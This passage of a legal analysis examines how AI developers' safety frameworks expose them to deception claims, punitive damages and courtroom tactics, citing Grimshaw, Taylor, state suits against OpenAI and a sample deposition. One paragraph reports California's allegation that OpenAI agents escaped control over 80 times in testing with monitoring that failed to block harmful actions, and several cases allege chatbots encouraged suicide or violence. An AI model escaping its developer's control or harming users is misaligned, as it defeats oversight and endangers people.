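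*Kasky* suggests that some buyers do care about strangers, since Nike evidently thought that the treatment of factory workers affected its sales. The best evidence of what an AI developer's customers care about would be in the developer's own files. In *Kraft*, the Seventh Circuit relied on the company's surveys, in which 71% of respondents rated calcium as very or extremely important to their decision to buy the product. The court also noted that Kraft had kept running the ads despite warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and others, and that an executive had wanted to keep the wording because sales were growing. In another Kraft survey, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they knew about the lost calcium, but this did not persuade the court.

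A regulator could look for similar records at an AI company, such as questionnaires in which customers asked about the framework or a sales presentation that used it to justify a higher price. Without such evidence, a claim based on an obscure clause about catastrophic risk would be weak.

### Who can sue?

Private people cannot sue under the FTC Act, so a victim has to use another law or wait for a public authority to act.

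| Who sues | Law | What they have to show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | FTC Act | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | An order to stop, and sometimes money through slower procedures |
| State attorney general | State consumer law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | In California, that the public is likely to be deceived | A court order, refunds and civil penalties |
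| Customer | The same California law | They lost money or property because of the claim | A refund or a court order |
| Competitor | Lanham Act, a federal law on false advertising | The claim hurt its business, often with a survey to prove what an implied claim conveyed | Damages or a court order |

Kasky did not say he had bought anything from Nike. At the time, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. California voters ended this in 2004 by passing Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

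A clinic that paid $24,000 for a subscription because of a false safety claim could still sue, but could recover at most what it had paid. It might also try to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53, because the California Supreme Court explained in *Kasky* that that law treats violations of other statutes as unfair competition. The developer would answer that the legislature left SB 53's penalties to the Attorney General.

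A rival might have more to gain. If it spent heavily on safeguards and lost a large contract to a developer that falsely claimed to have the same ones, it could seek its lost profits under the Lanham Act. The hospital in the main example is neither a customer nor a competitor, so it would probably have no deception claim.

### State lawsuits over AI safety claims

Several states sued OpenAI in 2026 over what it had told the public about safety. Florida was the first, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). On June 1, it sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Attorney General James Uthmeier said they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and put children at risk. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of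 attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection laws (City & State PA, 2026).

Phillips (2026) reported in October that eight states had filed consumer protection suits against OpenAI (*Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Arizona has also sued the company, accusing it of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). These suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, so they may not settle how courts will treat claims about catastrophic risk.

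California's November lawsuit is much closer to a dispute over a framework. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had "appropriate safeguards", including robust monitoring and secure testing environments. The state says these statements misled customers and the public, and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

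OpenAI could argue that "appropriate" and "robust" are puffery. The state would probably rely more on the statements about testing environments, because whether those environments could contain the agents is a question of fact. OpenAI could also point to its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it disclosed that its internal monitoring did not block harmful actions as they happened. Under *Cyberspace.com*, that disclosure would help only if it changed the net impression. People who had heard about robust monitoring were unlikely to look for the exception in a technical report.

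Materiality may be OpenAI's better argument. The agents escaped during internal experiments, and the state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, so the company can argue that its customers got what they paid for. The state could answer that customers also care whether their supplier's experiments endanger other people or the customers' own networks. The state might not need to win on materiality, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful and unfair practices, and its public nuisance claim does not depend on deception.

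## When does overriding a safety threshold show conscious disregard?

An override shows conscious disregard if the people who approved it knew that the release would probably hurt someone and deliberately failed to prevent the harm. Few overrides will meet this test. A developer can miss its own threshold, release the model anyway and turn out to be badly wrong, yet still have been no worse than careless. The answer usually depends on what the decision-makers knew and why they went ahead, so the developer's record of the decision may be the best evidence for either side.

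### From negligence to punishment

Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff who wins a non-contract claim can also recover punitive damages by proving oppression, fraud or malice. Malice is the most relevant of these to the hospital, and it includes "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Because the section excludes contract claims, a business customer could not get punitive damages just because the developer broke a promise, even if it did so on purpose.

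The plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable. Jurors who thought there was a 60% chance that the executives knew about the danger could not award punitive damages on that basis.

The leading case on conscious disregard is *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). The plaintiff alleged that the driver who hit him was an alcoholic with earlier convictions for drunk driving, and had been drinking while driving. The California Supreme Court held that the driver could have acted with malice even though he had not wanted to hurt anyone. The plaintiff had to show that the driver "was aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct" and deliberately failed to avoid them. In 1987 the legislature made the test harder to meet by adding the words "despicable" and "willful" and the higher standard of proof.

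The word "probable" is a problem for someone suing an AI developer, because frameworks are mostly about unlikely disasters. Suppose executives believed there was a 1% chance that criminals would use their model to do $500 million of damage, and a $1 million safeguard would have removed that risk. Leaving it out was negligent under Learned Hand's formula, since the expected harm was $5 million, but a 1% chance is hard to call probable. The hospital would do better with evidence that the developer expected some of its millions of users to carry out attacks, even if it could not identify the victims in advance.

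### Whose decision counts as the company's

Under section 3294, a corporation owes punitive damages for its employees' conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, or authorized or ratified the malicious conduct.

The California Supreme Court defined a managing agent in *White v. Ultramar* (1999), in which a convenience store worker said the company had fired him for testifying at a colleague's unemployment hearing. The court held that a managing agent must have "substantial independent authority and judgment", so that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The power to hire and fire is not enough. The manager who fired the worker supervised eight stores and at least 65 employees, and she qualified because she made most of the important decisions for her stores.

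Developers that reserve release decisions for their leaders make this part of the plaintiff's case easier. Anthropic's chief executive is an officer, so the company could not dismiss his approval of a risk as the act of a junior employee. Microsoft lets senior officers delegate the decision, so the parties could dispute whether the delegate made policy or only applied it. A person with power to waive the framework looks more like a policymaker. If an engineer secretly turned off a filter to speed up a launch, the developer might have to compensate the hospital but would probably not owe punitive damages unless its leaders had found out and approved.

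### Grimshaw v. Ford

The best-known case of a company paying punitive damages for a documented safety decision is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire, and the driver, Lilly Gray, died. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

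Ford had crash-tested prototypes and learned that the fuel tank could rupture at around 20 miles per hour. Engineers had identified several fixes, most costing less than $10 a car. A $15.30 package of changes would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing program, testified that the company's highest managers knew about the danger and the cheap fixes when they approved production. A report from a 1971 management meeting, also shown to the jury, recommended delaying a fix for Ford's cars by two years to save $20.9 million.

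The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount. Gray's family received about $560,000 and no punitive damages, because California does not allow them in wrongful death claims.

Any particular Pinto was unlikely to burn, but the court still found substantial evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injury to the public. The hospital could use this reasoning to argue that a developer need not have foreseen an attack on any particular victim. But the jury decided *Grimshaw* before the 1987 changes, so the hospital would need stronger proof than Grimshaw did.

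The court criticized Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". This criticism seems to conflict with Hand's formula, which requires a similar comparison. The two are compatible if the fault lies in knowingly leaving a serious danger in place when the fix is cheap, rather than in making the comparison. But jurors may not draw that distinction when they see a spreadsheet comparing deaths with lost sales.

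### How large the award can be

The U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, which exposed him to a judgment far above his coverage. The Utah courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the punitive award 6–3. It said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, a punitive award equal to it may be the limit.

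If the hospital proved $4 million of damage to its equipment, punitive damages would be $36 million at a ratio of nine to one and $4 million at one to one. The jury's original punitive award in *Grimshaw* was about 50 times the compensation and would almost certainly be unconstitutional today. The reduced award was about 1.4 times the compensation.

Courts also consider how blameworthy the conduct was and how the award compares with civil penalties for similar conduct. They treat disregard for people's safety as worse than causing purely financial loss, which would help a hospital whose patients were in danger. The developer would point out that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award, so one hospital would not be entitled to a billion dollars just because the developer is worth hundreds of billions. Total damages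 could still be very large if the same release injured many people and each sued.

### What a documented override proves

A clause that lets leaders accept residual risk allows an override under the policy, but a court can find malice even if no company rule was broken. Ford's managers could have followed every internal procedure and still have known that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous. The clause often makes someone write down the decision, and that record may show the test results, the objections, the alternatives and the name of the person who approved the release.

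The written justification OpenAI promises is supposed to draw on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", from external experts. If executives approved a release against the group's advice, a plaintiff would have evidence that the executives had received a warning. A recommendation in favor of the release would help OpenAI show that they had reason to think it was safe enough.

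Evidence that a model reached a threshold does not necessarily show that its developer knew harm was probable. A cautious rating, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, shows only that the company was uncertain. It would be odd if a developer that set its thresholds cautiously were more exposed to punishment than one that waited for proof of danger. A plaintiff should therefore look for evidence of actual danger, such as a successful attack during testing or reports that criminals were already using the model.

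Evidence that a company took precautions can defeat a claim for punitive damages before trial. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Superior Court* (2018), people who suffered losses in a California wildfire sought punitive damages from the utility. The fire had started after a tree touched one of its power lines. The company had a large program for inspecting and cutting back trees. The plaintiffs argued that it managed the risk badly, but the appeals court held that their evidence did not show conscious disregard. A developer could make the same argument if it had spent heavily on safeguards that proved inadequate. The argument would be less convincing if its executives had switched those safeguards off for the release at issue.

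### Three files

Suppose that the chief executive approved the earlier override, in which the developer released a model that had scored 88% against a target of 95%, and that criminals then used the model to attack the hospital. The evidence about the chief executive's decision could take three forms.

| File | Contents | Likely effect on punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and substitute safeguards | An analysis of the failed requests, a limit of 200 vetted customers, human review of alerts, and a new test in two weeks | Strong defense, if the safeguards were real |
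| Commercial reasons only | A warning from the safety team and the chief executive's reply: "Our rival launches Tuesday. Waiting costs us $30 million." | Serious risk, especially if the warning described a likely attack |
| No record | The test score and the release date, but no explanation | Uncertain, and often too little for the hospital to meet its burden of proof |

With the first file, the hospital could still win on negligence, for example by showing that poor vetting let the attackers easily obtain an account. But because the chief executive tried to reduce the danger, it would be hard to prove that he deliberately failed to avoid it. This defense would fail, and the file would become evidence of deception, if he knew that the staff had never reviewed any alerts, or if someone had written the analysis after the attack and backdated it.

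The second file most resembles the evidence in *Grimshaw*, but a commercial motive is not malice by itself, since every company considers what a delay will cost. The result would depend heavily on the safety team's warning. If the team had written, "The model missed our target by seven points," the chief executive might honestly have thought the danger was small. His reply would be very hard to defend if the warning had said, "Criminals used the test version to break into two clinics, and we expect more attacks." The hospital would also want to show that he had a practical alternative, such as delaying the model's cyber features while releasing the rest.

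In the third file, the missing explanation does not prove that the executives knew anything, and the hospital has to prove what they knew. They may have carelessly failed to look at the score, which supports negligence but not conscious disregard. The hospital could use messages or testimony from the safety team to show what they knew. If the developer had promised to document its reasons, as OpenAI does, the hospital could also ask why it had not. If the developer intentionally destroyed a record, California jurors may infer that the contents would have hurt the developer's case.

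A lawyer worried only about punitive damages might therefore prefer no file to the second one. That is an unfortunate incentive, but a developer that avoids records cannot later prove that it weighed the danger carefully, and its employees will probably have discussed the release in messages anyway. A developer that expects to have good reasons for its overrides should want to write them down at the time.

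### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are the closest real examples. Many plaintiffs accuse a developer of weakening or bypassing its safety process, but no court appears to have found that an AI developer did so with conscious disregard.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their seven claims include negligence, wrongful death and a survival action, which is a claim that Adam could have brought if he had lived. California allows punitive damages in a survival action, but not for wrongful death. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for conversations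 about suicide before Adam died.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT. This argument is mainly about causation, but OpenAI could also use the referrals as evidence that it had tried to prevent harm.

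The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them. That could be strong evidence of negligence, but an automated alert is not enough for punitive damages. Under *White*, the family has to connect the knowledge to an officer, director or managing agent, so they would need evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew the system was flagging conversations like these and letting them continue.

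In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the estate of Suzanne Adams makes the allegation closest to a documented override. Her son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The estate alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" to release the model. If it proved this, it would have little trouble attributing the decision to the company. It would still have to prove what the objections were, because an objection that the staff needed another week of tests is very different from a warning that the model would reinforce violent delusions. The case resembles the hospital's in that the estate is suing over the death of someone other than the user.

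On February 3, 2026, a judge ordered 12 cases, including these two, to be coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order temporarily halted challenges to the complaints and did not decide whether the allegations were true. There were 33 coordinated cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. They could still seek punitive damages through negligence claims.

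Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, describes OpenAI's "deliberate and voluntary decision to release a dangerous and defective product". The word "deliberate" echoes the test in *Taylor*, but almost every product release is deliberate. The plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI's leaders deliberately failed to avoid a danger they knew was probable.

Other cases are in federal court. The estate of Adams's son is also suing OpenAI, and in a procedural ruling in April 2026, a judge allowed that suit to proceed because he doubted that the state case would resolve it (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).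 If a court accepted that, the plaintiff would have difficulty winning punitive damages unless she could show that OpenAI's leaders knew the model was likely to encourage someone to commit violence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot, along with its founders and Google in 2024 after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

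The negligence claim survived because Garcia alleged that the developers knew about the risks when they released the chatbot, according to Fathom, an AI policy organization. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law say she also sufficiently alleged that Google knew about the harms. As in *Signet*, the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so these rulings did not establish what anyone actually knew. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide what they knew or whether they acted with conscious disregard.

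### Claims based on general warnings

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 similarly accuse it of moving from one release to the next with insufficient testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not fulfill. Iowa added a separate claim about tests of autonomous agents. The unfulfilled pledge is weak evidence of conscious disregard unless the states can connect the missing research to a danger that executives knew about.

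A lawsuit from November 2026 relies on even broader statements. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups quote the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on the dangers of AI. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". The groups seek an injunction rather than damages, so they do not have to prove malice under section 3294.

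The hospital could quote the same statements to show that AI executives take catastrophic risk seriously, but the statements would add little to its claim for punitive damages. Amodei's estimate covers the future of the whole technology, including other companies' models, and Altman made his remark years before ChatGPT existed. Neither shows what anyone knew about the model that criminals used against the hospital. A one-page memo about that model's failed cyberattack test would be much more useful.

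## How do trial lawyers use a company's own safety rules, and does vague wording stop them?

Vague wording rarely stops trial lawyers, because they have well-known methods for getting a company's own witnesses to make it specific. But vague wording does let a well-prepared witness reject the strictest version of a rule. Judges also limit these methods, mainly by stopping lawyers from urging jurors to protect their community or to demand more than reasonable care.

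### Rules of the Road

In 1996, the plaintiffs' lawyer Rick Friedman was suing an insurer over its handling of a claim. The jury had to decide whether the insurer had a "reasonable basis" for its conduct, and Friedman worried that jurors didn't know what a reasonable insurer would do. Before closing argument, he made a chart of rules for handling claims, based on his expert's uncontested statements and admissions by the insurer's own experts and staff. He won a substantial verdict and later turned the idea into a book with Patrick Malone, *Rules of the Road* (2006).

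In the second edition, Friedman and Malone (2010) argue that companies win cases they should lose because of complexity, confusion and ambiguity. A word like "reasonable" leaves some jurors too unsure to act and lets others invent their own definition. The lawyer should therefore give them concrete rules. *Rules of the Road Technique*, a set of slides based on the book, lists the features of a good rule:

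- It requires the defendant to do, or not do, something specific.
- Jurors can easily understand it.
- The defense cannot credibly dispute it.
- The defendant broke it, or at least broke its spirit.
- It exists to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered.
- Proving that the defendant broke it would make a verdict for the plaintiff significantly more likely.

Lawyers look for these rules in statutes, textbooks, industry guidelines and the company's own manuals. They put some in the complaint, so that the company has to admit or deny them. They also ask the company's witnesses to agree to them in depositions (sworn interviews before trial). By trial, they should have no more than about a dozen rules.

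In one of Friedman's cases, an eight-year-old girl in Alaska had to cross a 50 mile-per-hour road to reach her school bus stop, and a car hit her in the dark before the bus arrived. The bus company said the far side had a wider shoulder and made the route more efficient, which sounds reasonable. In cross-examination, Friedman got a witness to agree that a child's waiting area should be on the same side of the road as the child's home unless that would be unsafe. Jurors could apply that rule much more easily than the word "reasonable".

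Friedman and Malone claim that no effective defense exists against their method in a case that deserves to win. That is too strong, partly because the method does not fully match the law. They choose "conforming with established standards or rules" from the dictionary meanings of "reasonable", but under *Wright* a company can break its own rule and still have acted reasonably. The slides warn lawyers not to suggest that their rules are the law.

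For a lawyer trained in this method, "appropriate safeguards" is a familiar problem, and the lawyer can make it specific in the same way.

### The Reptile method

David Ball, a trial strategist who had studied an early copy of *Rules of the Road*, developed a more aggressive method with the lawyer Don Keenan, published as *Reptile* in 2009. *Shadow Tort Law* (Abraham 2022) explains that the name comes from a neuroscientist's questionable theory that a "reptilian" part of the human brain controls instincts such as aggression. Ball and Keenan advise lawyers to make jurors feel that the defendant threatens them and their families, so that they get angry and award large damages.

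The lawyer first shows that the company broke a safety rule, often its own, and then presents the violation as a danger to the whole community. The lawyer emphasizes the worst harm the conduct could have caused, even if the plaintiff suffered much less. Ball and Keenan also tell lawyers to argue that "second-safest is always negligent". That overstates the law, because a reasonable company can sometimes reject an extra precaution that costs too much.

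AI frameworks contain plenty of material for this method. Developers describe attacks that could kill large numbers of people, and a lawyer whose client lost only equipment might want to read those descriptions to the jury.

There is little evidence that the method works. Supporters have credited it with more than $8 billion in verdicts and settlements, but that figure does not show what the same plaintiffs would have received without it. Abraham found no reliable evidence either way on whether the method improves plaintiffs' results, but he thinks lawyers would not have written hundreds of articles about it if it had no influence.

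In a Massachusetts case, a jury found for the plaintiff, but the judge declared a mistrial because of the lawyer's closing argument, according to Justia's *Fitzpatrick v. Wendy's Old Fashioned Hamburgers of New York, Inc*. The plaintiff won again at a second trial but received much less. The closing argument may have inflated the first award, but two juries can also value the same injury differently.

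The claim that jurors dislike companies that break their own rules is more plausible than the theory about jurors' reptilian brains. Campanini describes this dislike as common knowledge among defendants, and adds that jurors facing complex tasks often look for an easy way out. A trucking defense lawyer quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking gives plaintiffs' lawyers another reason to rely on company rules, because many jurors have made driving mistakes themselves and may excuse them in others. Few jurors will have released an AI model, so they are more likely to be confused by the developer's decision than to sympathize with it.

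### How courts have ruled

Defendants often ask judges to ban the Reptile method before trial. In *The “Reptile Theory”*, a plaintiff-side survey, Haines and Maalouf (2022) conclude that courts routinely refuse. Bexis (2019), a defense-side blogger, lists dozens of orders restricting the method, including about 30 from California trial courts, although many contain little reasoning. The surveys conflict less than they seem to. Both cite *Walden v. Maryland Casualty*, in which a Montana federal judge refused to ban the method as a whole but prohibited one type of argument.

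Judges who refuse a ban usually say they cannot tell what it would cover. In *Baxter v. Anderson*, a Louisiana federal court complained that the defendants had given it "nothing objective to consider". In *Novotny v. Weatherford*, another federal court said that no law supported banning an entire trial strategy. In *Aidini v. Costco Wholesale Corporation* (2017), Judge Andrew Gordon of the federal district court in Nevada declined to issue a blanket order based only on Costco's suspicions. He said the plaintiff might be allowed to argue about what a reasonable person in the community would do, but he prohibited "golden rule" arguments, which ask jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's place.

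Defendants do better when they object to particular arguments. In *Brooks v. Caterpillar*, a Kentucky federal court barred arguments that played on jurors' fear for their own or their community's safety, because they appeal to passion and prejudice. In *Woulard v. Greenwood Motor Lines*, a Mississippi federal court excluded "non-specific 'safety rules'" as irrelevant and likely to mislead, though the plaintiff had not opposed that request. A developer could use *Woulard* against a slogan such as "technology companies must keep the public safe", but it would have more trouble excluding a commitment from its own framework about the model at issue.

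In *Castleberry v. DeBrot* (2018), the Kansas Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of about $907,000 to the family and estate of Barbara Castleberry, who had a stroke the day after seeing her doctor. The court allowed an expert to testify that a doctor must never "needlessly endanger a patient", because this helped explain why the expert thought Castleberry's doctor had fallen below the standard of care. But it ruled that the family's lawyer should not have asked jurors in closing whether they wanted "safe medicine or unsafe medicine", because the question invited them to decide according to their own preferences and suggested that their verdict could affect medical care elsewhere. The court let the award stand because the remark probably had not changed the result.

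Courts also disagree about whether lawyers may ask about safety rules in depositions. In *Estate of McNamara v. Navar* (2020), a federal judge in the Northern District of Indiana barred a lawyer from asking a truck driver about "safety rules" and their purpose, because the driver was not an expert and the lawyer had not explained what evidence the questions would produce. Franklin & Prokopik's *Caging the Reptile* (2021) contrasts this with *Beach v. Costco*, in which a Virginia federal court refused a similar request, partly because it was too early to decide what a jury could hear. An AI company's safety officer would have a weaker objection than the driver, because an officer who helped write and apply the framework can testify to what the company did without guessing about hypothetical cases.

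Appeals courts have given little guidance on Reptile tactics. Abraham found only three appellate decisions since 2009 that ruled directly on their merits, because trial judges rarely write opinions on such matters and the losing side seldom finds an appeal worthwhile. Much therefore depends on the individual judge. The type of claim matters too. A California federal magistrate judge wrote that urging jurors to "send a message" is generally improper when punitive damages are not at issue, so the hospital might have more freedom if it sought them.

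### A sample examination on "appropriate safeguards"

Suppose the developer in the hospital example promised "appropriate safeguards" for models that reach its cyberattack threshold, and reserved the right to decide which safeguards are appropriate. As in the earlier example, an outside team tested the safeguards before each of the developer's previous nine releases, but not before the release of the model the criminals used. The hospital's lawyer questions the developer's safety officer in a deposition.

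| Subject | Lawyer's question | Unprepared answer | Prepared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Are your safeguards meant to stop criminals from attacking places like hospitals? | Yes. | Yes, that is one of their purposes. |
| Absolute rule | So safety always comes first? | Always. | We make every reasonable effort to be safe, but no model is free of risk. |
| Example | Would an untested filter be an appropriate safeguard? | No, of course not. | Not for a model this capable. We tested ours ourselves. |
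| Past practice | Did an outside team test the safeguards before your last nine releases? | Yes, we always do that. | Yes. Most of those releases had new safeguards. |
| Concrete rule | So you should not release a model like this until an outside team has tested its safeguards? | Correct. | Not in every case. Our framework leaves the choice of tests to us. |
| Violation | Did an outside team test them this time? | No. | No. They had tested the same safeguards in March. |

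The unprepared officer has given the lawyer a rule that jurors can easily apply: do not release such a model until an outside team has tested its safeguards. The officer has admitted that the developer broke this rule. The word "appropriate" no longer protects the developer much, because the developer's own officer has explained what the word required. If the officer changes the explanation at trial, the lawyer can read the earlier answers to the jury.

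The prepared officer has avoided both absolute rules, but the lawyer can try a softer one. Friedman's bus stop rule had an exception for unsafe places, and the hospital's lawyer could likewise ask, "Should you use an outside team unless you have a good reason not to?" The officer can hardly say no. The lawyer would then ask what the reason was, who accepted it and where they wrote it down. The questioning continues, but it is now about how the developer used the discretion it reserved.

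The prepared answers help only if they are true. If the March tests covered the same safeguards and the new model was no more capable, jurors might find that another test was unnecessary. If internal messages show that executives skipped that test to meet a launch date, the officer's explanation would damage the company's credibility as well as its defense. Preparation can also be difficult because, as Abraham notes, senior executives are often less willing to spend time on it and may treat the questions with contempt.

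The developer's lawyer can object to a question such as "So safety always comes first?" The officer would normally still have to answer, but the objection lets the developer ask the judge later to exclude the answer. At trial, the developer would also ask for, and probably get, an instruction that the law, not the framework or the officer's opinion, sets the standard of care. But jurors could still hear about the nine earlier tests, and the hospital's lawyer could argue that reasonable care required a tenth.

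### Which wording holds up?

| Wording in the framework | How well it holds up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety always comes first." | Badly | The officer must accept an impossible standard or contradict the company |
| "We will apply appropriate safeguards." | Badly | The officer has to explain what was appropriate, and the lawyer can compare the answer with past practice |
| "We may ask an outside team to test a model." | Fairly well | The officer can deny that the test was mandatory, but not that it was possible |
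| "Executives may release a model that has not passed every test." | Partly | The release broke no rule, but the lawyer can ask about the executives' reasons |
| "An outside team will test all new safeguards. We may reuse safeguards that passed within the past six months if the model is no more capable." | Well, if the developer complied | The officer can point to a stated exception and prove that it applied |

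The slogan in the first row might be harmless puffery in a deception case, but it is risky in a deposition because few safety officers will want to disagree with it. The developer's best hope may be that the judge excludes the slogan as too general.

The last version is the most precise, and it would be the most damaging if the developer had ignored it. The lawyer could show the jury the sentence without needing the officer to agree to anything. But a developer that had complied could defend its decision with the March test results, which are more convincing than an officer's explanation of "appropriate" after a lawsuit has begun. The developer could keep the vague public wording and still get some of this benefit by giving its staff written guidance on when they need an outside test. The hospital could obtain that guidance in discovery, so the developer would have to follow it too.
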